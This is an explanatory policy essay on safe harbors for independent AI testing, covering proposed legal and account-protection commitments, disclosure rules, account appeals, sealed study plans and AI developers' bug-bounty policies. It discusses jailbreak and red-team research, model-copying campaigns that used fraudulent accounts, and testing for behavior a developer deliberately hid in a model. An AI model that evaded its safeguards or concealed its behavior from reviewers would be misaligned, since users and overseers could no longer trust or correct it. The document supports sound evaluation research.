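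In the fall of 2020, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers whose browser plug-in collected political ads from users who had agreed to share them. The researchers kept going, and Facebook suspended their accounts.

After failing to get a voluntary promise, the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a law, which Alex Abdo and four co-authors drafted in a January 2022 white paper. The bill would bar civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform, as long as the project aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern. The researcher would also have to protect users' privacy, take care not to mislead them, and avoid materially burdening the platform.

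The bill expressly covered scripts and research accounts, including accounts for invented users with different political views. The political audit uses almost exactly this method. But the bill defined a platform as a service where users interact with each other in public, so it would not have covered a private conversation with a chatbot.

### The open letter and the paper of March 2024

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues took the idea to AI companies in March 2024 and went back to asking for a voluntary promise not to sue. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported that more than 300 people had signed their open letter by then, including academics, journalists, lawyers and people in creative work. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number later passed 350.

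DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. The first was a legal safe harbor for good-faith research into safety, security and trustworthiness, provided the researchers follow well-established rules for disclosing flaws. The second was fairer access, with independent reviewers handling researchers' applications, which would also protect rule-abiding researchers from suspensions.

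The signatures are good evidence that many people in the field want protection, but weaker evidence that the lack of it had stopped the signers from doing anything, because signing a letter takes little effort.

Longpre and 22 co-authors published a paper alongside the letter. One co-author was Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned twice. The paper includes draft wording for the promise, which a company could adopt with little or no change.

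### The model commitment

Longpre and colleagues propose a general promise and four specific ones, all of which apply only while the tester follows the company's disclosure policy.

| What the company promises | Claim it removes |
|---|---|
| No legal action over good-faith research, and no threats of it | Any claim by the company itself |
| No claim for circumventing the technical measures that protect its services | Section 1201 |
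| To treat the research as "authorized" | CFAA and similar state laws |
| To waive conflicting terms of use and usage policies, for the research only | Breach of contract |
| To "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith if someone else sues | None, but it may help the tester's defense |

The general promise also covers threats, which matters because a lawyer's letter alone can end a student's project. Read literally, the promise would rule out a defamation suit over the published results, since that is legal action against a good-faith researcher. A cautious company lawyer would probably want to narrow the promise, so a tester should check the final wording.

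The waiver of terms helps the political audit most, because the company would agree not to enforce its terms against the tester for using a script, invented users and extra accounts. The waiver would cover only the audit, so she could not rely on it to sell the answers to a rival developer as training data.

A company that declared the research authorized could no longer argue that a contract term had made it unauthorized. This could help a tester who opens a new account after an automated ban, a situation in which *Sandvig* offers little reassurance. Unless the company had told her individually to stay away, she could argue that its published policy still authorized her research when she returned.

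This part of the draft, however, mistakenly has the company authorize "your security research", although the whole purpose of the proposal is to protect research that is not about security. A judge would probably read the sentence together with the rest of the document, which covers any behavior of the AI system, but a company that wants to protect bias audits should still change the wording. HackerOne's 2026 version for AI, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, avoids the problem by authorizing good-faith testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome".

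The promise not to sue under Section 1201 is mostly reassurance, because the Register of Copyrights concluded in 2024 that the common testing methods probably fall outside the statute. It would matter more to someone extracting a system prompt, the one target on which NTIA disagreed with the Register.

The older software policies, such as Dropbox's and the disclose.io template, also cover accidental violations made in good faith. The 2024 draft does not expressly cover them. Under its wording, the company's promises hold "as long as you comply with our policy", so a tester who sends her report a week late might lose all of those protections. Adopting the older language would easily fix this.

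### What testers would have to do in return

Longpre and colleagues took the tester's duties from the rules that companies already set for security research:

- She tests only the systems that the policy covers.
- She reports any vulnerability promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If releasing them would break the law, she keeps them confidential for as long as that is true.
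- She does not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other users' experience.
- She does not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, she stops testing, reports it immediately and deletes every copy.

The political audit meets most of these conditions easily. Its questions will not disrupt a service with millions of users, and the answers contain nobody else's data. The auditor's main concern would be scope. The draft lets testers investigate behavior that the usage policy forbids, but the company still decides which systems the promise covers. If it listed only the API, her audit of the app would have no protection.

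The privacy rule is harder on someone who studies whether a model reveals personal information from its training data. Suppose a prompt makes a chatbot print a stranger's phone number. The tester has to stop, report it and delete the number, which is what most people would want after a single accident. But she can't measure how often the model does this, and she has deleted her evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite studies of this kind as examples of valuable outside research, so a company that adopted the draft would do well to agree on separate handling rules for them. For example, it could let researchers keep an encrypted copy of the data until publication.

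In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) called the duties "verifiable". Most of them are. A company can look up when a report arrived and which system the tester used. It is harder to verify whether the tester meant to reach someone else's data or came across it by accident, and disputes are likely to be about questions like that.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

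When Longpre and colleagues reviewed companies' policies, Meta and Anthropic both had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. GitHub likewise keeps the "sole right" to decide whether a violation of its bug bounty policy was accidental or in good faith.

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company does not decide who is covered. A company is a poor judge of the motives of someone who has just embarrassed it. If it alone decides, a tester can follow every rule and still not know whether the promise covers her until she has published and the company has reacted. She then faces the most risk when her findings are most damaging, and those are the findings the public most needs to hear.

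Someone still has to decide whether a project met the conditions for protection. Longpre and colleagues expect this question to arise after the research, with testers justifying their actions in court if necessary. Abdo and his co-authors had also left the decision to the courts, and said that a researcher who was sued would have to show that her project met the conditions. HackerOne advises companies and researchers to try to agree, and to consult accepted best practices if they can't.

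A court is a fairer judge of good faith than the company, but it rules only after someone has sued the tester, who then has to pay a lawyer to raise the safe harbor as a defense. The draft does not include a cheaper arrangement, in which the company would take disputes about good faith to an outside arbitrator at its own expense before suing. This would cost the company very little if such disputes are as rare as they seem to be.

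The draft protects "anyone conducting good faith research", with or without a university post. The Knight Institute had given several reasons for basing protection on conduct. People without formal credentials do a lot of useful research and journalism, "journalist" is notoriously hard to define, and a platform or government that could decide who qualified would have power over its own critics. A narrow legal definition might also violate the First Amendment.

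A rule limited to academics would have excluded Southen, for example. (The 2024 paper relies much more on universities and other institutions when it turns to protecting accounts from bans.)

### Whether a malicious user could claim protection

A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails could say he was only testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that this excuse would not protect him, because the protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure policy, and a court would look at what he actually did. Sending the emails would break the law, and never reporting anything to the company would break the policy.

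A promise that covers only lawsuits would probably do little to encourage abuse. Companies mostly deal with abusive customers by closing their accounts, which a legal safe harbor would still let them do. A fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to change his plans because the chatbot's maker has promised not to sue honest researchers.

The difficult case is a tester who follows the rules but still causes harm. They might report a jailbreak, wait 90 days and then publish a working prompt that thousands of people copy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) goes too far in claiming that safety testing creates no additional risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws regardless. The published prompt would still help a bored teenager, even if a skilled adversary may not need it. The better argument is that the confidentiality period gives the company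 time to fix the flaw before the teenager sees it. Longpre and colleagues were more careful in the 2024 paper, acknowledging that others might weigh the risks of misuse differently and calling for more empirical work on the trade-off.

Critics have also argued that conditional promises protect researchers too little. When Dropbox published its policy, Boing Boing's *Dropbox has some genuinely great security reporting guidelines* (2018) objected that the company still reserved the right to sue researchers who ignored its guidelines. The article called for companies to promise never to use the CFAA or Section 1201 to punish anyone for disclosing a flaw, even if they hadn't followed the rules.

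The objection also applies to the 2024 draft, and is strongest against its rules on publication. A company can reasonably keep its right to sue a tester who copies customers' records, because she has harmed someone. But a tester who harms nobody and publishes after 60 days instead of 90 has mainly inconvenienced the company. One solution would be to make protection from lawsuits depend only on the rules against harm, and to treat the publication timetable as a request.

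### Whether the promise is worth making

Klyman and colleagues give two reasons why a promise not to sue would be useful, even though no AI developer appears to have sued a good-faith tester. First, much of the published research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they study, and people without such connections may be less willing to risk a lawsuit. Second, some research organizations put projects through a legal or institutional review, and a reviewer who reads the terms of service may block a study that the company would not have objected to.

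The point about reviewers is the more persuasive of the two. A university lawyer has little reason to approve a project that plainly breaks a contract, even if nobody has enforced the contract so far. A written waiver would give her a reason, so it could allow more studies to go ahead even if the number of lawsuits stayed at zero. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies stall at review, however.

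Klyman and colleagues report that some companies liked the idea of promising not to sue, but that many legal teams are averse to risk and several companies had said they would not change their policies unless the government compelled them. The promise should be easy to make for a company that has no intention of suing, but its lawyers have some reason to resist. They would be giving up a legal option the company might later want in a case they can't foresee, and they would get no credit for the research the promise made possible.

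### Withdrawing the promise

A company can generally withdraw a voluntary promise for the future. The 2024 draft has no notice period and no rule about which version applies to a study already under way. This is a serious gap for a tester in the middle of a six-month audit.

The mobile voting company Voatz had a public bug bounty program with a promise not to sue, but it still reported a student to state authorities after the student examined its app. Critics said Voatz then rewrote the safe harbor to exclude what the student had done. Stanford CIS (2020) records that more than 70 security experts, companies and organizations, along with a member of Congress, signed a letter in September 2020 disputing Voatz's account. CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz* reports that Voatz had also announced that it couldn't "guarantee safe harbor" to people who accessed its live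 election systems. Voatz denied ever reporting a researcher to the FBI.

HackerOne now tells companies that they may not remove a safe harbor retroactively, and calls the statement a "binding commitment". Whether a court would agree depends on ordinary contract law, and a tester would have several arguments:

- She could say that the company made an offer to the public and that she accepted it by doing the research under its rules.
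- She could say that she reasonably relied on the promise, which can be enough to hold someone to it even without a contract.
- Under the CFAA, she could say that she had authorization on the day she used the service, whatever the company decided later.

The CFAA argument looks the strongest, because liability under the statute depends on whether access was authorized at the time. The contract arguments are less certain. If the terms of service state that they are the entire agreement between the company and the customer, the company could argue that a promise on a separate web page doesn't count.

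A company that intends to keep its promise can settle most of this by putting the safe harbor into its terms of service, stating that the version in force when testing began governs the whole study, and giving several months' notice of any change. If the company hasn't done this, a tester should at least save a dated copy of the policy before she starts.

She should also read the conditions about timing. HackerOne's 2026 statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active". If the company closed the program in the fifth month of her audit, before she had reported anything, the wording might not protect her first four months of work.

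### Ninety days of confidentiality

Security researchers wait to publish a flaw because attackers can use it until the company repairs it. Ninety days is a compromise that gives the company time to write a fix without letting it put off the problem indefinitely. Evans makes the same point for Dropbox, which asked for a reasonable time to fix a flaw but did not reserve the right to take forever.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to the political audit. Nobody can exploit the fact that a chatbot refuses conservatives more often than liberals, so secrecy protects only the company. If the tester reports her result on September 1, the 90 days end on November 30, and people who use the chatbot to read about candidates in a November election will not learn of the bias before they vote. The company may also update the model during the wait, which is good if it removes the bias but lets the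 company dismiss her finding as out of date when she publishes it.

She could argue that the confidentiality duty doesn't apply, because it covers "vulnerability details" and a difference in refusal rates is not a vulnerability. She could also read the duty as letting her announce the difference and hold back only the details. But a careful tester will not want to risk her legal protection on either reading. It would be simpler for the policy to require a waiting period only when publication would help someone cause harm.

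Some existing rules are stricter than the draft. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy asks security researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without notice from the company, though Anthropic adds that it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Some bug bounty programs go much further, with confidentiality terms that can prohibit researchers from ever sharing what they found, according to USENIX's *Everything Old Is New Again*, the summary of a 2025 talk.

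Longpre and colleagues do not directly answer the objection about delay, but they heard in conversations with other researchers that people unsure of the rules sometimes delayed their findings or shared them only with close contacts. A clear 90-day limit could lead such people to publish sooner, though it would delay a journalist who would otherwise have published the next morning.

### Third parties, the police and the word "indemnify"

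A company can give up only its own claims. If a tester examines an app built on another developer's model, a promise from the app's maker does not stop the developer from suing. A film studio could also sue the tester for publishing near-copies of its films, and a private person could sue the tester for repeating a chatbot's false accusation. The company's offer to confirm the tester's good faith might help the tester's credibility in court, but it would not defeat a valid copyright or defamation claim.

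A company also cannot stop a criminal prosecution, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal covers only civil liability. Some requests, particularly for certain images, can be illegal whatever the tester's purpose, and only governments can change that. The promise to treat research as authorized should still help against a CFAA charge.

The 2024 draft could have included a promise not to report testers to the police, which would have added only half a sentence. The company promises not to threaten or bring legal action, but it could still report the tester, and the Voatz case shows why that matters. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and HackerOne's AI statement has a similar promise.

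In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed "indemnifying public interest safety research", and the open letter also used the word "indemnify". *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version published that July, has "protecting" in the same place.

Indemnifying someone is legally different from promising not to sue her. A company that indemnifies a tester agrees to cover her losses, normally including losses from claims by other people. If a film studio sued the tester and she spent $150,000 on lawyers, a company that had indemnified her would owe her that money, while a company that had only promised not to sue would owe her nothing.

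The model commitment never included indemnity, even in March, so the new wording describes the proposal more accurately. A company also seems more likely to agree to a promise without indemnity, since few would accept open-ended costs from lawsuits against strangers. GitHub, for example, states that it cannot "defend, indemnify, or otherwise protect" researchers from third parties. The tester in the film studio's lawsuit would therefore have a supportive letter from the AI company but would have to pay her own lawyers.

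## The 2024 proposal to protect testers' accounts

A company that promised never to sue the tester behind the political audit could still close all 34 of her accounts. Unlike a lawsuit, this requires no lawyers, evidence or judge, and the company's software may do it before any employee has looked at the case. The waiver of terms in the 2024 legal commitment would help her only a little, because a company may also reserve the right to suspend customers who have not broken its terms, as OpenAI does.

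Losing an account is worse for someone who studies chatbots than for someone who studies social media. Klyman and colleagues point out that the content on AI services is not public, so a researcher needs an account to see it. Longpre and colleagues argue that bans also deter honest testers from investigating flaws that malicious users continue to exploit. They therefore proposed a technical safe harbor, which protects accounts, alongside the legal one.

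### The four commitments

The draft opens with a general promise that the company will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, as long as the tester follows its disclosure policy. This is softer than the legal draft, in which the company simply promises not to sue. Four commitments follow:

- The company will not limit research because the research may be against its interests.
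- It will offer an access program in which independent reviewers assess research proposals openly and on time.
- It will offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers' accounts if it turns out to have penalized good-faith work.

The first commitment would bar the company from banning the tester for embarrassing it, but this is hard to enforce because the company can give another reason. If she publishes a damaging result on Monday and loses her accounts on Tuesday, the company can cite her script. The commitment would therefore do little for her without the appeal, in which a reviewer could ask whether the company also closes the accounts of customers who run similar scripts and publish nothing.

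A tester can appeal only if she knows the company has acted against her account, but the draft doesn't require the company to tell her when it slows the account down or restricts its features. Adding one sentence that requires notice would fix this.

A tester whose account is reinstated may still have lost her study. The draft also does not specify who decides whether the research was in good faith, although Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the sole judge of this when it came to lawsuits.

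### Advance review by a university or nonprofit

Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to carry out these promises. In the first, someone other than the company approves the research before it starts:

1. The company chooses a partner, such as a university, a government program or a nonprofit, and gives it API keys (codes that identify whose program is sending a request).
2. A researcher applies to the partner, which decides whether to approve her.
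3. She sends her questions with a key that the company can trace to the partner.
4. If anyone misuses the key, the partner answers for it.

This spares the company most of the work of screening applicants, and the people who choose among them have no reason to protect its reputation. Longpre and colleagues suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that shares computing and AI resources with researchers. NAIRR would also help choose the partners, because the scheme would fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

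It is less clear what "responsible for any misuse" would mean for a partner. If the company could cancel the key, one careless student might end access for every other researcher at her university. If the partner had to pay for harm, its lawyers would want to read each proposal. Either way, the partner would get little credit for good studies to offset the blame for bad ones, so it would probably turn down some valuable but awkward projects.

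NAIRR is not entirely independent either, since AI developers donate some of the credits it distributes. The political audit tests the app, so an API key is no use for it, and the partner would need a supply of app accounts as well.

As a precedent, Longpre and colleagues cite a partnership in which the University of Michigan is the intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The data come from a large study of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, and an archive at the university vets outside researchers who want to use them. One paper from the study, published in *Science* in 2023, measured how much the political news seen by liberals and conservatives on Facebook differed.

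Meta's archive is good evidence that a big technology company will let a university decide who gets access, but weaker evidence that the approach suits tests of a live service. The archive holds records of past events, so Meta can't change them when a critic applies. An AI company produces each answer on request and would know that the request came from a research partner, so it could change its answers.

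### Later review through an appeal

The second design is for companies that don't want to share control over access. The company suspends an account, the tester appeals and explains what she was doing, and a reviewer compares her explanation with the account's history. If the work was in good faith, she gets the account back.

Longpre and colleagues want the company to publish its criteria and the outcomes, so that outsiders can pressure it if it treats legitimate research badly. For example, if the company turned down every appeal from people who study bias, other researchers could see that.

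The difficulty is that anyone the company catches can claim to be a researcher. In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues deal with this by combining the appeal with pre-registration, in which the tester tells the company about her study before she starts. The form would cover her name, API key, institution, co-investigators, research focus and timeline, and any sensitive topics that break the usage policy. She would report flaws through the same platform, so that the company could connect each report to the study. When the company's systems flag an account, this would happen:

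1. The company looks for a matching form. If there isn't one, it can suspend the account.
2. If there is one, the company considers whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fit the stated topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw too early.
3. If she passes on all three and the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to her organization or supervisor.
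4. She can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The company can ask the head of her department whether the institution stands by her work.

Longpre and colleagues expect these checks to rule out the vast majority of malicious users. That is plausible, because few malicious users could get a department head to vouch for them. But the checks would also have excluded Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney on his own, unless he had found a recognized organization to sponsor him.

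The third step is the weakest part of the design because it lets the company suspend a tester who has met every condition. The appeal is then the tester's only real protection. The proposal recommends an independent reviewer but does not require one, so a company could adopt the whole procedure and have its own staff decide every case.

### How registration can spoil an audit

The form also lets the company know in advance which requests belong to a study, so a dishonest company could save its best answers for those requests.

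This can go wrong even if the company is honest. Suppose an employee sees the political audit on the list and tries to keep the company's promise by exempting the 34 accounts from some of the safety filters, so that the automated systems don't interrupt the audit. If those filters are the reason the service blocks conservatives more often than liberals, the tester will find no difference, because the test accounts are getting a service that no customer gets.

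Registration can also deter people from taking part. In his 2024 talk, Longpre suggested that some researchers worry about losing the chance to work at the companies they test. A form listing every investigator would give their names to a potential employer before they had found anything.

Under advance review, a partner's key could hide the researcher's name, which would help with that fear. But the key would still mark every request as research, and the political audit works only if the company doesn't know it is being tested.

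If testers could appeal suspensions without registering first, the audit would stay confidential for longer, but only until the first suspension. If each of the 34 accounts independently has a 2% chance of suspension during the study, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. When the tester appeals, she tells the company what the account was for, and the company can then search for the same questions and find the other 33. She should analyze any answers she collects after that point separately and tell her readers when the company found out.

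The interruption is a smaller problem if she plans for it. She can pair each conservative account with a liberal one, ask both the same questions on the same day, and drop the whole pair from the analysis if the company suspends either account. Losing one pair out of 17 would remove about 6% of her answers. Losing half the pairs for the 30 days of an appeal would probably end the study.

Companies could do much less damage by leaving a tester's account open during an appeal, unless the tester's questions were dangerous. The 2024 proposal doesn't include this, and it would be a useful addition for an audit about politics.

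### Why an audit can look like model copying

Companies have good reason to be suspicious when a group of accounts sends scripted questions, because a rival could be using the answers to copy a model without permission. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

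A single request of this kind can look innocent, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That prompt looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The political audit has the same pattern on a small scale, with nearly identical questions on a narrow topic from several accounts. The two kinds of requests can even cover the same subject. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

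The campaigns that Anthropic described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) were much larger. The company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The table compares some of the reported traffic with the lower and higher estimates for the audit.

| | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political audit | 1,364 to 2,280 | 34 | 40 to 67 |
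| Moonshot, one ten-day period | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Three companies, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |

The audit involved far fewer exchanges than a copying campaign. The smallest campaign in the February report, DeepSeek's, involved over 150,000 exchanges, or about 110 times the audit's 1,364. On its busiest day, Alibaba ran 1,364 exchanges about every 40 seconds. These figures come from Anthropic, which uses them to argue for export controls on AI chips. But even if the DeepSeek figure were ten times too high, that campaign would still have been 11 times the size of the audit.

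The last column shows why a company can't find the campaign just by looking at each account separately. If all of Moonshot's requests went through that network, each account handled about as many requests as one of the tester's accounts would. The company has to connect accounts to each other, and a system that does that can find a small audit too.

Anthropic has since tightened its defenses and says early evidence suggests that copiers now get 90 to 99% less data (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. The classifier that blocks extraction attempts has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

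That rate is low, but at exactly 0.1%, 1,364 harmless requests would produce about one mistaken block on average. The classifier looks for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, so the political audit should have fewer mistaken blocks than this, while a study of how Claude explains its decisions might have more. A mistaken block is much less serious than a ban, although 许 notes that the company now charges for some blocked requests and puts stricter limits on accounts that keep trying.

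As part of the same response, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs in February, because they were among the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. A university affiliation is therefore less convincing than Longpre and colleagues assumed in the 2024 proposal. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. The political audit's 34 invented users couldn't pass such a check, so an appeal would have to verify the tester herself and accept that the users don't exist.

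The difference in scale suggests a compromise that the 2024 draft doesn't include. A company could promise not to ban a verified tester for volume or repetition alone as long as her study stays below, say, 10,000 requests. Someone who wanted to copy a model using 150,000 exchanges, as in the DeepSeek case, would need 15 studies, each with its own verified tester, and 16 million exchanges would require 1,600. Some honest benchmarks need more than 10,000 requests, and those could go through advance review.

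### Requests for dangerous help

Limiting the number of questions does not help when the questions themselves are dangerous, because a single good answer may be enough to cause harm. A red teamer who asks 20 questions about growing a pathogen also looks just like someone who wants to grow one.

A company also can't rely on a record of responsible reporting, one of the factors considered in the 2024 appendix, to identify good-faith researchers. Anthropic describes a hacker who broke into companies and extorted them, and who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of those companies. Those bug reports would have looked like good-faith research.

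Advance review makes more sense here than for the political audit. A biosecurity specialist can check the tester's plan before she obtains anything harmful, and the university can make sure she stores the answers safely. She can no longer test the service without warning, but without advance review the company would have to guess afterward whether it had helped a terrorist.

The approval should protect her account without switching off the filters, so that her results still apply to the public service. She may still want to compare them with a few answers from an unregistered account, which she could do with harmless questions.

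### A sealed study plan

For lower-risk work like the political audit, there is a possible middle course between registering with the company and registering with nobody. The tester could leave her plan with an outside body, which would open it only if she appealed:

1. Before she starts, she deposits a plan with a university library or a nonprofit. It lists her accounts, questions, dates and maximum number of requests.
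2. The outside body checks who she is, records the date and keeps the plan sealed. The company learns nothing.
3. If the company suspends an account, she asks the body to show the plan to whoever is reviewing her appeal.
4. The reviewer checks that the account is on the list and that its history matches the plan.

If a fraudster wrote such a plan after the company caught him, its date would show that he wrote it too late. The tester tells the company about the audit only if something goes wrong.

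Nobody appears to have proposed this for account appeals, and no AI company appears to have tried it. Researchers already use most parts of the method to prove that they didn't change their hypothesis after seeing the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, time-stamped its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry that also lets researchers keep a plan private for a limited period.

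The outside body is essential because a company reviewing an appeal would have no reason to trust a date that only the tester recorded. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the research team froze its plan on October 26, 2026, and computed a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A reader can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but the team acknowledges that only its own private repository records the time, so a skeptical reader has to take the date on trust.

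The closest published idea is in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which recommends that red teams register their sampling plans and decision criteria in advance, and that independent bodies hold some test material under controlled access. These measures are meant to make results more credible and keep tests useful for longer, not to restore testers' accounts. Brundage and colleagues also cite PREP-eval, a forthcoming protocol for registering AI evaluations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concludes that research using AI agents as experimental subjects has developed largely without such practices.

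Someone could abuse sealed plans by depositing 20 of them and opening only the one that fit what the company caught him doing, so the outside body would have to tell the reviewer how many he had deposited. A company copying a model could also deposit a plan, but a plan for 2,280 requests would not cover 150,000. Honest testers also change their plans midway, as *Frontier Lag* did on some points, so the body would need to accept dated amendments.

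The plan could make a suspended tester's appeal much faster. Checking an account against a list takes minutes, and a company that can ban an account within two hours could reasonably promise to answer such an appeal within two days. The plan would not prevent the suspension, however, or keep the rest of the audit secret once the tester appealed.

A tester would be fully protected only if the company agreed in advance to accept sealed plans. Even without that agreement, she can deposit one now, at little cost, and use it as evidence in an ordinary appeal or, if the company sues her, in court.

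## What companies have promised since 2024

The two drafts that Longpre and colleagues published in 2024 protect testers only if a company adopts them. OpenAI moved partway toward the legal draft before the paper was public, and HackerOne released similar wording for AI research in January 2026. There has been little visible progress since then. Anthropic has made the clearest current promise of any large developer, but it covers only security flaws. Most programs that allow other kinds of testing require testers to identify themselves.

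### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere (which sells language models to businesses) and Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi). According to a later Stanford HAI policy brief, none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research only, though Meta's also covered some flaws in its Llama 2 model, such as leaks of training data. Cohere had no formal safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its API. Testers had to immediately report any output that broke the rules and could use it only to document their results. The policy was generous in letting people attack the model itself, but permission to test is weaker than a promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues listed no safe harbor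 for Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

OpenAI had a researcher access program, and Anthropic gave some researchers limited early access. Meta let people download Llama 2, which removed the risk of suspension for tests of the model itself.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced their usage policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification when blocking a request. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and Anthropic has since added one. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, Midjourney had also suspended researchers more often than any other company, so having an appeals process is weak evidence that a company treats testers well.

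### OpenAI's addition of model safety research

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies came to a full legal safe harbor, but they were unsure which activities it protected. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply.

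The word "academic" could describe either the researcher or the research. If it describes the researcher, the promise leaves out journalists and independent testers such as Reid Southen. "Model safety" is also unclear. It might include political bias, but OpenAI's publication policy at the time referred to "safety or bias problems in our models", which suggests that the company considered safety and bias separate.

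Even so, this is the best evidence that the proposal changed a company's policy. OpenAI widened its promise after reading a draft, without a lawsuit or new law forcing it to.

### Six developers in late 2026

A bug bounty's scope determines which reports a company will pay for, while a safe harbor determines which testers it promises not to sue. A company could refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still promise not to sue over them, but a tester shouldn't assume it has made that promise.

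The table shows the position as of December 5, 2026, with the date of the latest evidence for each company. "Not established" means that this evidence is inconclusive, so the company may still have a policy.

| Company and date of evidence | What it covers | Who judges good faith | Limits on publication | Protection from suspension | Do ordinary accounts qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 to March 2026 | Bounties for security flaws and some safety flaws, but not general jailbreaks. Current safe harbor wording not established | Not established | Nondisclosure agreement for the biology bounty. Otherwise not established | Not established | Yes for the biology bounty, after approval. Otherwise not established |
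| Anthropic, May 2026 | Safe harbor for security flaws. Model content and responses are out of scope | Anthropic alone | Written confirmation needed first | None in the bounty policy | No, testers must use a HackerOne address |
| xAI, file that expired in June 2026 | Bounty for security flaws, email address for jailbreaks. Safe harbor not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No for security testing, which needs a HackerOne address |
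| Google, October 2023 and March 2024 | Bounty for security flaws and some abuse. No safe harbor listed in 2024, current position not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta, March 2024 | Safe harbor for security and some privacy flaws. Current position not established | Meta alone in 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
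| Midjourney, March 2024 | No safe harbor listed in 2024. Current position not established | Not established | Not established | Appeals in 2024, but no promise to researchers | Not established |

None of this evidence establishes a current promise for tests of bias, or for tests that look for behavior the developer has deliberately hidden.

The entries for Google, Meta and Midjourney are old. Google's entries come from the paper and from the rules for AI bug reports that Google (2023) published on its security blog. Those rules excluded a harmful answer if the same information was already available online. All three companies may have improved or worsened their policies since then.

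### Anthropic's promise and its limits

Anthropic's current promise, in its public bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026, is not to pursue legal action over research if the tester "in our sole determination" makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had objected to almost the same condition in 2024. Anthropic softens its condition by saying it will generally presume good faith if the tester follows the rules.

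The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope. Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but the safe harbor doesn't cover testing for them. The policy doesn't mention bias, which is presumably out of scope too because it concerns the model's responses.

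Hidden behavior is also a poor fit. A researcher looking for the invisible safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have been looking for something Anthropic had added on purpose, which would be hard to call a vulnerability in the company's code, even though customers had good reason to want to know about it.

Anthropic forbids testers from revealing even the existence of a vulnerability until the company gives written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the confirmation, although its policy refers testers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A slow company could therefore delay publication for a long time without formally refusing it.

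The policy is better than the 2024 draft in one respect. If Anthropic changes its rules, the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that testers have already reported. The policy does not guarantee this for unreported findings.

### OpenAI's two public bounties

In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and leaves the detailed rules to its bug bounty page. The policy contains no promise not to sue, so a tester has to check whether the bounty page still includes the 2024 wording on academic research.

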